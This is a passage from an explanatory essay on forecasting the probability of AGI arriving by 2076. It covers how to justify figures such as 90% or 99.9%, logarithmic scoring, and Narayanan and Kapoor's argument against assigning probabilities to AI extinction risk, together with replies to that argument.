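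Someone who says 50% rarely has to defend it, so it is easy to give that number without thinking. Many people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. We can check by also asking how likely they think AGI is by 2036 and by 2126. If they answer 50% for both, they are implying that AGI has no chance of arriving between those years. Someone who answers 15% for 2036 and 70% for 2126 has at least given the question some thought.

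Maya's 90% needs much more evidence than Leo's 40%, and it is higher than most groups of forecasters would give. She can defend it if she thinks AGI is very unlikely to be impossible, expects researchers to find another method if today's methods fail, and has allowed for wars and bans. Her number is then unusual among forecasters but still respectable in all three senses, at least in AI circles. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2076, people should trust her judgement somewhat less, but they shouldn't conclude that she was irrational, because she gave that outcome a 10% chance.

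A probability of 99.9% is much harder to justify. Even a 1 in 200 chance that a war or another disaster delays AGI past 2076 would limit it to 99.5%. Anyone who holds it also has to be almost certain their reasoning has no serious mistake. If a mistake would send them back to Laplace's 41%, the chance of one has to be below about 1 in 590 even if they are otherwise completely sure, and few people can be that confident in any argument about the next fifty years.

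The logarithmic score penalizes this kind of exaggeration heavily. Someone who says 99.9% instead of 90% gains 0.15 bits if they are right and loses 6.6 bits if they are wrong, so they should expect to benefit only if the true probability is above about 98%. If they are wrong, a listener who had trusted them as much as a forecaster who said 50% should now give them about 1/500 as much weight as the other forecaster.

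But 99.9% can be reasonable with a lower threshold for AGI. If today's systems already meet someone's definition, AGI by 2076 is close to certain under it. A milder example is the 2024 Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040, defined by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was so weak that the forecast meant little for policy.

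### Declining to give a number

A fifth person might refuse to give any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known defence of this refusal, though they write about the risk that AI destroys humanity and what governments should do. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable theory, and that neither exists for human extinction by AI. For asteroids, by contrast, scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur.

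Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster without either kind of support can only guess. They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. They think such numbers mostly reflect how much different groups worry about AI. A government that restricts what people can do should give them a better explanation than estimates of this kind.

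They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to forecasting as an academic activity. They also think governments can sensibly use forecasts of milestones, such as what AI can do on particular tests or how it affects jobs. AGI by 2076 falls somewhere between those milestones and extinction. Its threshold is vague and its deadline distant, but people have tried to build hard technologies before, and the priors based on those attempts, 12% and 41%, differ in odds by a factor of only about 5. That is a lot of uncertainty, but far less than in the forecasts of extinction. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise figure for AGI by 2076, but not to ignore the question.

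A reader replied that uncertainty counts against confident claims on either side. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is a rather confident claim given their view that nobody can estimate that risk. Hickman (2024) argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. She works for Metaculus, which publishes such probabilities.

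Another reply is that demanding strong evidence is different from claiming that nothing can be known. It is reasonable to say "I would need a stronger argument before I changed my estimate", or to prove that a specific kind of prediction is impossible, such as where a pinball will be after a certain number of bounces. Someone who says that nobody can predict anything about AGI because there are too many possibilities has done neither. The physicist David Deutsch has pointed out that to know a future discovery in detail, we would already have to have made it. This means we can't describe the missing ideas now, but it doesn't rule out estimating roughly how long they might take to find.

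Someone who distrusts single numbers can give a range. A person who says "between 20% and 80%" is telling us that AGI by 2076 is worth preparing for and that they wouldn't bet heavily either way. If they make every fifty-year plan as though AGI won't come, they are acting on a probability near zero, and we can fairly ask them to defend that probability.

Some people decline to give a probability because the number wouldn't affect what they do. The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts make no difference to someone with a good plan, and that people like discussing timelines partly because it feels like a game. This is a sound reason for a campaigner who would do the same work at 20% as at 95%, but not for a government setting pension rules, because the right rules may be quite different at those two probabilities.
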